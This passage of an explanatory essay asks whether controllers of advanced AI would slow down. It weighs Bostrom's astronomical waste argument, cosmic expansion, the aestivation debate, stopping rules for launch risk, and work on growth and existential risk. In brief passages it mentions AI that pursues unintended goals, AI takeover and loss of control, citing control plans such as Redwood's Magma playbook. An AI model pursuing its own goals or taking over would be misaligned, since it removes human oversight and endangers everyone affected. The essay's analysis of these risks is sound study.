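# Would those who control advanced AI choose to slow down? The astronomical waste argument and the motives for speed

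## What does it mean for a controller of AI to slow down?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence, and governments increasingly treat it as a source of national power. Whoever is ahead has some choice about the pace. Suppose one developer is two years ahead of everyone else. It could start training a larger model immediately. Or it could spend a year testing its current model and learning how to keep later ones under human control, and if nobody else sped up in the meantime, it would still be a year ahead. It could also sell the model to anyone who will pay, or keep it in-house to do research.

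A controller is the person, company, state or coalition that decides how fast the most advanced AI is developed and used. Whether a controller should hurry, and whether it would want to, are harder questions than they look, partly because "slowing down" can mean quite different things.

### Three speeds

The Monday meeting is about how fast to develop more capable AI. People who argue about the pace of AI often also have in mind the growth of industry once machines can do most of the work, or the settlement of space.

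AI becomes more capable mainly through larger training runs and better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that Will MacAskill co-wrote at the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computation used in the leading training runs grows about 4.5 times a year. Each year, better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Together, these trends increase the effective size of the best training runs more than tenfold a year. A developer can slow this growth by training its next model later, or by moving its researchers and chips to other work.

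Industry would speed up later. At present, human labour limits how fast factories can multiply, because another machine is of little use without somebody to run it. Once AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled workers, machines could extract materials, make parts and assemble more machines, so the industrial base could double repeatedly without waiting for people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one doubling might take a few years, or even a few months. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates roughly one year, compared with a few decades now. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work.) It uses the US government's tables of what every industry buys from every other to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if machines supplied the labour cheaply.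 Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* reports about the same figure even under heavy regulation. A controller could hold this growth back while its AI kept improving, for instance by refusing to let its models run factories.

The settlement of space would begin with small probes, each carrying enough information and machinery to start building on arrival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that about ten billion galaxies could be within reach. At 99% of the speed of light, probes could get to the ten nearest star systems in around a decade and to most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. Energy would not be a great obstacle for an advanced civilisation, because the minimum needed to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at that speed is less than a minute of the Sun's output. Since nothing travels faster than light, a controller has little say over how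 long the journey takes and mostly decides when the probes leave.

These speeds depend loosely on one another. Large-scale settlement needs the industry and the industry needs the AI, so a controller that holds back AI delays everything that comes after it. Slowing industrial growth would also slow AI somewhat, because more factories would supply more chips and electricity for it. But a controller could still develop very capable AI quickly, use it to cure diseases, and put off settling space for a thousand years.

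A controller may also want to slow AI while industry grows quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Economic growth stays very fast under this plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes to a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. So an argument for delaying superintelligence is not by itself an argument for slowing industry, and showing that settling other galaxies can wait does not show whether medical cures can.

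### Ought and would

The ethical question of whether the developer ought to hurry is separate from the question of whether it would, which depends on what its directors want for themselves and what their investors and rivals push them to do. One board might accept that waiting is right but train the larger model anyway because its investors insist. Another might care nothing for ethics and still wait because its members are already rich and see little to gain from moving faster.

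The astronomical waste argument is about what a controller ought to do, while the argument from weak motivation is about what a controller would do. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that each year of delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of possible lives, but he concluded that safety should come before speed. The argument from weak motivation holds that people whose preferences are satiable, in the sense that they already have nearly everything resources can give them, have little reason to rush for more.

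The two arguments are compatible, and each affects the other's practical implications. The ethical question is mainly whether anyone should restrain controllers if they are likely to hurry on their own, or push them if they are likely to move slowly.

Both arguments use some terms from ethics and economics, and the Monday meeting can illustrate most of them. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If launching a new model has a 90% chance of saving a million lives and a 10% chance of causing two million deaths, its expected value is 900,000 minus 200,000, or 700,000 lives saved. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. If the developer delays a model by a year and that model would have found a malaria treatment, the lives the treatment would have saved in that year are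 an opportunity cost of waiting.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

How bad extinction would be depends on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, possible future lives count as much as existing ones, so failing to create good lives is a loss. On the person-affecting view, only people who exist now or will exist anyway count. Suppose that everyone now alive chose to have no children and then lived a long and happy life. Someone who holds the impersonal view would regret the good lives that never followed, but someone who holds the person-affecting view would see no loss, because the choice harmed nobody.

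A controller might want to launch early because of pure time preference or background risk, which are easy to confuse. Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, and economists express it as a yearly discount rate. At 1% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about 37% of a life saved today, even if both rescues are equally certain. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than the AI launch, and it accumulates during a delay. If nuclear war had a probability of 0.1% each year, the risk over fifty years would be nearly 5%. A controller with no pure time preference could therefore still prefer an early launch. For an individual, the largest background risk is usually death from old age, which matters a good deal to a seventy-year-old controller who hopes AI will find a cure for aging.

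### Who sets the pace

How far a controller of AI can act on its conclusions depends on its lead, which is the time its nearest competitor would need to match its present capability. Burning a lead means using some of that time for safety work instead of further capability. For example, a developer with a two-year lead burns half of it by spending a year on testing.

Two years is a generous assumption for a company. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies against misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) by how much political will supports them, and therefore by how much time they leave for safety work. A leading company acting alone can use its lead of two to nine months. With US government support there are one to three years, and with strong international cooperation about ten. In his Plan D, the company barely supports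 the effort, and a small team inside it works with limited computing power.

A company can change course fastest, since few people have to agree, and AI companies have recently announced short pauses. But a company cannot make its competitors wait. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* imagines a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, whose leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the danger but would otherwise be inclined to proceed. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a playbook for an imaginary developer called Magma, considers three possible outcomes: the company safely automates its own research and keeps scaling up, helps bring about a long coordinated pause, or destroys itself as a company. The pause would give the most time, but Magma cannot bring it about without other people's consent.

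A state has more room to slow down. It can order every developer on its territory to stop, or pool their chips in a single project, so that competition between its own companies no longer sets the pace. It cannot control rival states, so its freedom to slow down lasts roughly as long as its lead over them. That lead may be hard to measure, since rivals have strong reason to hide how close they are.

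A coalition that includes every serious competitor has nobody close behind it, so it can wait for as long as its members can trust one another to keep the agreement. They may agree to wait for a date or for a condition to be met. *AI 2040* sets a date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers behind it do not think people can stave off superintelligence altogether, only slow it down until the world is ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead hold development back until it can go ahead safely. A delay with a condition attached might last five years or a hundred, which affects how much is lost by waiting.

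A controller of AI might not need anyone else's agreement to slow down if it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological and other advantage large enough for complete world domination. It is debatable whether anyone has ever had one. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested the United States in 1945, which alone had atom bombs and might have used them on Soviet cities before the Soviet Union could recover. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942.

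A two-year lead does not amount to such an advantage by itself. The leader would have to turn it into power over other people, who might act first. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it more likely that somebody would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would begin taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its bombs, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so for itself. Directors who control the most advanced AI in the world may still answer to a government that can intervene at short notice.

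The controller with the most freedom would be a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would be an example. An agency with a decisive lead in AI might become a singleton by using its superiority to stop others from catching up. Its lead would then no longer run out, and it could decide on its own to end an arms race or a race to colonise space.

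A singleton could still have internal disagreements. Bostrom allows that it could contain a great variety of groups with their own goals, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. These groups might then press it about how fast to go, much as people press governments now. A world government would also not count as a singleton if there were independent colonies within reach of Earth, so a singleton that let settlers become independent could lose the freedom that had allowed it to choose when they left.

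Bostrom's examples also include a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. Such a machine would set the pace according to its own goals, and one would have to know those goals to predict what it would do. Here, "controllers" means people and institutions that still decide what their AI does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly lists a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. For a human controller, losing control to the AI is one of the risks to weigh before starting the next training run.

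## How much does a year of delay cost, on the astronomical waste argument?

On the most cautious figures that Bostrom gives, a year's delay in settling space means about 10²¹ fewer human lives (a one followed by 21 zeros). The same delay loses about a billionth of what settlement could ever achieve, and perhaps less. Both figures can be right, but the first makes it seem much more important for a controller to hurry.

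### Counting the lives

Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people, so the longer this takes, the more potential lives are lost. Bostrom estimates the number of these lives for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

Bostrom starts with about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so such computers around all the stars would perform 10⁵⁵. A human brain performs at most roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computers could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century is about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

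He also gives a version without digital minds, in which about 10¹⁰ biological humans, slightly more than Earth's current population, live around an average star. The rest of the calculation is the same.

| | Digital minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
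| Lives lost per year | 10³⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Lives lost per second | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

Some of these inputs are much more speculative than others. The number of stars comes from ordinary astronomy. The figure of 10⁴² operations comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and depends on molecular nanotechnology that nobody has built. The figure for the brain depends on how much of its activity a computer would have to copy, and Bostrom assumes that simulating a convincing environment would take little extra computation. The digital version also requires that a simulated brain has experiences. The biological version avoids these problems, though people would still have to travel to the stars and build somewhere to live.

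Bostrom holds that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge. His two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, yet even the lower one implies that a thousandth of a second of delay loses more lives than there are people on Earth. If that estimate were a hundred billion times too high, a year's delay would still lose more lives than there are people on Earth. But this defence fails if one of the inputs is zero, because waiting would lose none of these lives if people could never reach other stars.

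The lives counted must also be ones that would not exist without human settlement. Bostrom notes that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that no alien civilisation would have settled much of it before humans could get there.

### What has to be true about value

Bostrom was addressing utilitarians, who want to bring about as much well-being as possible, but his argument requires weaker assumptions than utilitarianism. It works equally well if a good life consists of close relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. It does require that possible lives count, as they do on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting view. People now alive may still have their own reasons to want speed.

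The argument depends on these future lives being worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because most people think that even present lives are usually worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide decent conditions. But if the average life in space were neither good nor bad, delay would lose nothing of value, and if it were miserable, delay would be beneficial.

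Value also has to add up across people, so that a good life counts for as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. Bostrom allows that someone might also care about things like diversity, which may grow more and more slowly as the population rises. The loss from delay is still enormous if a significant part of what they value keeps adding up, but far smaller if no part does. For example, if nothing were gained beyond the first trillion lives, a hundred stars with 10¹⁰ people each would provide those lives within a century, and it would hardly matter when anyone reached the other stars.

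Finally, the argument needs a life to count for about as much whenever it takes place. Bostrom says that some degree of pure time preference would leave the conclusion unchanged, but a constant yearly rate would have to be extremely low. At 1% a year, 10²¹ lives five thousand years from now count for less than one life today. Lives at the centre of the supercluster would be much later still, since even light takes about 50 million years to get there.

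Discounting the future by 1% a year makes the total value of settling space far smaller, but a year's delay then loses 1% of that total instead of a billionth. A controller who discounts this way has less at stake in space but, in proportion, more reason to hurry.

### From lives to fractions

A controller has to weigh the cost of a delay against its benefits. If waiting would make the whole future slightly better, or slightly more likely to happen, the number of future lives multiplies both the cost and the benefit, so it cancels out. The cost that matters is then the fraction of the future lost to the delay.

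Suppose the supercluster could support 10²³ biological humans for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, that is 10³⁰ lives. A year's delay would lose 10²¹ of them, or one in a billion. With digital minds, the total is 10⁴⁵ lives and the yearly loss is 10³⁶, which is again one in a billion. The fraction doesn't depend on the population, because it is one year divided by the number of years available. This is why Bostrom could calculate such enormous losses and still conclude that safety matters more than speed.

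The fraction is the wrong figure if a controller delays for a reason that makes no difference to the long-term future, such as saving its investors some money. No long-term gain would then offset the loss of 10²¹ lives, which would be appalling on the impersonal view.

Delay also causes a loss that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how fast this happens. A signal that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. This region, which Ord calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the proportion of volume lost each year is three times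 the proportion of radius lost, or 3 in 16.5 billion. That is about one part in 5 billion, or roughly three galaxies a year.

At this rate, a delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, a delay of 50 million years 1%, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, nobody could leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies (including the Milky Way) that gravity will keep together. Slower spacecraft can reach far fewer galaxies, but delay removes nearly the same share of them at any speed of at least 2% of the speed of light.

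In an earlier book, *The precipice*, Ord (2020) acknowledged that the loss of whole galaxies might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste", but he argued that the relative loss is what matters. Waiting a year would be worth it if it allowed settlers to make even one part in 5 billion better use of each galaxy they reached.

Ord's figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion keeps a constant density. If the expansion accelerated faster than the model predicts, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit to how many galaxies a civilisation could reach.

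The starlight that Bostrom regards as wasted may be a small part of the loss from delay. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so it loses less than one part in ten trillion of its mass as light each year. If a civilisation could turn a reasonable share of ordinary matter into energy, almost all the fuel would remain after a year's delay and could support nearly as many lives as before. Bostrom's count would then greatly overstate the loss, and the main loss from waiting would be the galaxies that had moved out of reach.

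### How soon settlement could start

A year's delay in AI delays settlement by a year only if nothing else is holding it up. If rockets or factories would take another ten thousand years anyway, having AI a year sooner might not help much. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate how long preparing for settlement would take once machines can copy themselves and do any task without human labour.

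Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, throw the material into space and make it into mirrors that collect more sunlight, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to make each batch of collectors and put it into orbit, and they assume that half the planet's material is suitable. On these assumptions the machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

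Within six hours, the collectors would then supply enough energy to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Fusion-powered probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light could reach about 760 million galaxies. At 99%, antimatter-powered probes could reach about 4 billion. A speck of dust could destroy a probe at that speed, so the plan includes forty probes for each galaxy.

The six-hour figure depends on each probe delivering only a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid and start building copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is reasonable because an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak, but nobody knows how to make such a machine. They repeat the calculation with a 500-tonne machine, the size of one that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. Launching these would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the type of rocket. Even in 11,400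 years, only about two millionths of the affectable universe would move out of reach.

If Armstrong and Sandberg's engineering is roughly right, machines could begin settling space within decades of being able to build one another, and a year's delay in AI would delay settlement by almost a full year. They consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the most doubtful. With ten times as many large dust particles, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group at all, and most of the galaxies that a delay seems to waste would have been out of reach anyway.

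### Whether to use the resources quickly

Bostrom's estimate treats energy as wasted if nobody is using it now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that an advanced civilisation might leave energy unused on purpose. They suggested that astronomers see no sign of aliens because the aliens are aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer.

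Their argument concerns the cost of erasing information. A computer makes occasional errors, and correcting them gradually fills some of its memory with random bits, which it has to clear before it can use that memory again. Random bits are disordered, and physicists measure disorder as entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so when the computer clears its memory it has to pass at least as much entropy to its surroundings, normally as heat. The warmer the surroundings, the more heat this takes. To erase one bit, a computer in surroundings at temperature T must use an energy of at least

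E = kT ln 2,

where k is a constant of nature. This is Landauer's principle. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that it can retrace every step, but it still has to correct errors.

The faint radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Each unit of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy at that point, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. Starting early would gain little, because efficiency grows exponentially and energy used earlier would power almost no computation by comparison.

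In practice the gain would be smaller. Close to the minimum temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster would take about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues think 10⁻⁸ kelvin is more realistic, and the universe should reach that temperature in around 270 billion years. A civilisation that waited until then could still compute a few hundred million times as much as it could now.

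If they are right, most of the lives that Bostrom counts as lost to delay are not lost. A civilisation that cared about the total number of digital lives would save this year's energy for later, when the same energy could support far more of them. It would still want to collect matter early, before the expansion of the universe carried it out of reach.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that there is no need to wait. The kT ln 2 formula applies when a computer sends its entropy into surroundings that are already as disordered as they can be at that temperature, like the background radiation. But the universe today is full of matter far from this state, and that matter can absorb the entropy instead.

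Take a hot object and a cold one. An engine placed between them can do work as heat flows from the hot object to the cold one. The work can clear a memory by pushing its entropy into the cold object, and this can continue until both objects are at the same temperature. If their entropy was S at the start and could be at most S_max, the number of bits erased is at most

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2).

This formula doesn't include the temperature of the background radiation, so a civilisation that does this now can erase exactly as many bits as one that waits a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues use the term "negentropy" for the gap between S_max and S, and by their rule one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any time.

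Waiting does help once the matter has reached a single temperature, because the only difference left to exploit is between the matter and the background. Suppose that the matter is at 300 kelvin. On their formula, a civilisation that waits until the background has cooled from 3 kelvin to 0.003 can erase about a thousand times as many bits as one that uses the difference straight away. The civilisation that doesn't wait cannot make up the loss later, because its matter has already cooled to the temperature of the background. But even at this stage, instead of waiting, a civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use that as the cold object, for as long as it had fresh matter to build containers with. So it would have no reason to start waiting until it had taken control of all the matter within reach and exhausted it.

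The disagreement is mainly about what the universe already contains. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a computer could erase information by using up an ordered store of something other than energy, but they assume that somebody would have to do work to create such a store unless nature supplied it. Bennett and colleagues answer that nature supplies such stores in vast quantities, which seems correct for the present universe. Both sides simplify by treating the background radiation as an unlimited place to put heat. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that if it is effectively finite, this could undermine both the original argument and their reply.

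Neither side gives a controller a reason to use resources quickly once it has them. Sandberg and colleagues think early use is a mistake, while Bennett and colleagues think it makes no difference until the matter runs down. Bennett and colleagues do think a civilisation should take control of as much matter as it can, because negentropy that nobody controls goes to waste. A controller persuaded by either side could therefore send out probes, secure the galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach, and leave most of what it gained untouched for billions of years.

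## Does the argument favour speed or safety?

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, even though delay is costly. A delay would make the good future start later, whereas an existential catastrophe would prevent it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody today could realistically delay their settlement by more than years or decades. He therefore argues that even a slight effect on whether settlement happens matters more than any effect on when. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

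### What a percentage point is worth

Suppose a civilisation could use the supercluster for a billion years and would get the same value from it every year. A controller has an AI so powerful that its failure could be an existential catastrophe. The controller can launch the AI (start using it) now, with a 1% chance of such a catastrophe, or wait until launching it is perfectly safe. Launching now gives a 99% chance of a billion years, which is 990 million years on average. Waiting is therefore better if it takes less than 10 million years.

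For a span of this length, raising the chance of success by one percentage point justifies a delay of at least ten million years. A percentage point is worth more when success is less likely, so raising the chance from 50% to 51% would justify a delay of up to 19.6 million years. The justified delay also grows with the time available. If the main loss from delay is the galaxies that move out of reach, on Ord's figures it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of them.

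Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, and he simplifies utilitarianism to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Following this maxim doesn't always mean waiting, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that the AI might have helped to prevent could destroy civilisation while the controller is still testing it. The controller therefore has to weigh the dangers of waiting against those of launching.

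### When to stop waiting

Let p(t) be the probability that a launch at time t causes an existential catastrophe. Three things reduce the value of a successful launch as time passes: the yearly background risk h, the yearly fraction w of resources that go to waste, and the yearly discount rate d. Seen from today, the value of launching at time t is proportional to

(1 − p(t)) × e^(−(h + w + d)t).

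The first part is the chance of success, which rises as safety work reduces p. The second part shrinks every year. The controller should keep waiting as long as the first grows faster than the second shrinks, or

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) > h + w + d.

Suppose a developer could reduce p from 10% to 9% by testing its AI for a year. The chance of success would rise from 90% to 91%, a relative increase of about 1.1%. If h is 0.1%, w is one in a billion and d is zero, the year's delay gains 1.1% and loses 0.1%, so the developer should wait. Background risk accounts for almost all of the loss, a million times more than waste does.

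Background risk also shortens the delay worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The limit is ten million years only if waste is the sole loss from waiting. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it is about ten years.

The figure of 0.1% is little more than a convention. The economist Nicholas Stern used it in his 2007 review of climate change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) adopt it in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper on how technological progress affects the chance of survival. They also cite an estimate that natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Even if natural dangers were the only background risk, the expected loss from a risk close to that limit would still be about a thousand times larger than the loss from waste.

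A controller with pure time preference may reach the opposite decision. At a discount rate of 3%, a year's delay brings a loss of 3.1% and a gain of only 1.1%, so the developer should launch immediately. At 1%, the 10 million years of delay shrink to about one year, and the gain and loss in the example are almost equal.

A controller probably should not use such a rate for other people's lives. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others, such as future generations, received benefits. Economists have good reasons to discount money, which earns interest and is worth less to richer people, but these reasons don't apply to well-being itself. The chance that nobody will be around to enjoy a benefit is a good reason to discount it, but h already includes that chance.

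The rule depends much more on how fast the launch risk is falling than on how high it is. If p were stuck at 50% regardless of further research, the rule would favour launching at once. Waiting a century would leave the controller facing the same gamble, with a roughly 10% chance that something else would destroy civilisation first. This conclusion assumes that nobody can reduce the background risk in another way. If treaties and better defences against pandemics brought h close to zero, even very slow progress on safety would justify waiting.

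Safety work will probably bring smaller gains as the easy problems run out. Suppose that p starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, to 9%, then 8.1%, and so on. With h at 0.1%, the controller should wait about 22 years, until p is around 1% and another year would lower it by no more than h. If waste were the only loss from waiting, the controller should wait about 150 years, until p was one in a hundred million.

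A controller in danger would stop waiting much sooner. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war might use that figure as h, even though its own destruction is much more likely than humanity's. It would then wait only a year and launch at a risk of 9%. Progress on safety could even backfire with such a government. If its AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would hold back. But if somebody published a technique that reduced the risk to 8%, it would launch immediately. A more secure controller might have kept working for about another 20 years and launched at a risk of 1%.

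A controller should also look more than a year ahead. If p will stay at 10% for nine years and then fall to 5% because of a breakthrough, waiting all ten years raises the chance of success from 90% to 95%. That is a relative increase of 5.6%, and the delay loses only about 1% of the value at stake. A controller who looked only one year ahead would miss this, because each of the first nine years looks like a waste of time on its own.

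### Can faster progress be safer?

The rule so far treats background risk as constant, but new technology can raise or lower it. In an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If so, faster progress might end the dangerous period sooner.

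Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is nearly 10%. If everything happens twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. Speed would make no difference if later technology never became safe enough, because a catastrophe would happen eventually anyway. So in this simple model, faster progress either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

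Stopping permanently would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Their second argument is about wealth. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so it accepts dangerous technologies that make it richer. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it gives up more consumption for safety. Risk therefore first rises and then falls as technology advances. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

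In their model, risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of long-term survival only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the last. They simulate such a case, in which the yearly risk is 0.1% now and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is then about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

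This benefit is real but small compared with what safety work might achieve. Skipping ten years raises the chance of survival by about 1.1% in relative terms, or roughly 0.1% for each year skipped. The developer in the earlier example gains 1.1% from a single year of testing, so it should still take that year even if the simulation were accurate.

The result also depends on what causes the danger. It applies to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which comes from living with a technology, such as the risk of nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons. Launching a powerful AI is closer to a transition risk, which comes from introducing something new. If a developer finishes a dangerous project in half the time and the yearly risk doubles, the total risk stays the same. If the yearly risk quadruples because the developer skips tests, the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner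 accept that speed could raise or lower transition risk. Speed can still help if one safety measure protects against several dangers at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are working with viruses.

Speed may be harmful in the case of AI. A commenter in *Existential risk and economic growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, cites Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and currently gets less effort. Slower growth would therefore leave more time to solve the safety problems.

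A controller that trains larger models sooner also does not speed up everything equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology advances faster but safety measures improve no faster than before, so a catastrophe that humanity might have avoided at the original speed becomes certain. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years of differential technological development (advancing safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones) could be quite valuable.

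The argument about wealth depends on governments paying for safety once they can afford it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. In a copy of the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter named Carl argues that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are.

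Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, objects that it might be better to stop growing if risk is low now but would later peak at a very high level. Stopping permanently is hard to defend on the impersonal view. At a risk of one in 10,000 a year, a stagnant civilisation would last about 10,000 years on average, whereas a 10% chance of getting past the peak and then surviving for a billion years gives an expected 100 million years. But a pause that lowered the peak would be better than either stopping permanently or growing without a pause.

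In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is usually positive and may easily be high. This is a strong argument against stopping technology altogether but a much weaker one against delaying a single dangerous launch for a few years.

### Bringing the future forward or changing its course

Ord's framework helps explain why speed usually matters less than safety. He imagines a graph of the value humanity produces each year from now until its end, where the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Launching earlier shifts the curve to the left, while preventing a catastrophe can save the whole area.

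The value of reaching a better future sooner depends on whether that future also ends sooner. Leaving for a holiday a day early makes it a day longer only if the return date stays the same. Similarly, if humanity ends when its stars burn out, reaching a better future a year sooner adds a year of that future. But if humanity ends because of a technology it invents, faster progress may also bring the end forward by a year. The only change would then be that humanity spends one less year at its present level.

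Suppose humanity now produces one unit of value a year and could later produce 1,000 units a year for a billion years. The whole future is then worth about a trillion units.

| Change | Effect on total value |
|---|---|
| Everything happens a year earlier, but the end stays where it is | gain of 999 |
| Everything happens a year earlier, including the end | loss of 1 |
| Every future year is 1% better | gain of about 10 billion |
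| The chance of survival rises by 1% of its present level | gain of about 10 billion |

The last gain is about ten million times larger than the first, which matches Bostrom's exchange rate. Ord argues that bringing progress forward could be about as valuable as reducing existential risk only if the future were short or had a brief and extremely high peak. If humanity could expect to last a million years, a one-year advance would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival. He thinks improving the chance of survival by that much would be far easier.

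Astronomical waste belongs in the first row, since the stars burn at the same rate whether or not anyone has settled around them. But the burning of the stars is only part of what determines when humanity ends. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) argues that knowing so little about how humanity will end undermines the case for general progress. He recommends learning more about the connection between progress and extinction, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

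A permanent speed-up would be worth more than a one-time advance. If humanity could always achieve in 100 years what would otherwise take 101, the effect would keep growing. But Ord points out that somebody else would usually make the same breakthrough later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it start earlier. A controller that launches AI a year before somebody else would have may likewise advance progress by one year without permanently speeding it up.

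The third row of the table gives a controller another reason to wait. If the values of the people in charge at launch might guide civilisation permanently, a delay that made those values slightly better could be worth as much as a similar improvement in the chance of survival. The gain is lasting only if later generations could not make the improvement themselves.

### Does the arithmetic exaggerate the stakes?

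In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations like Bostrom's greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad grants that possible lives count but challenges the assumptions about how many there will be.

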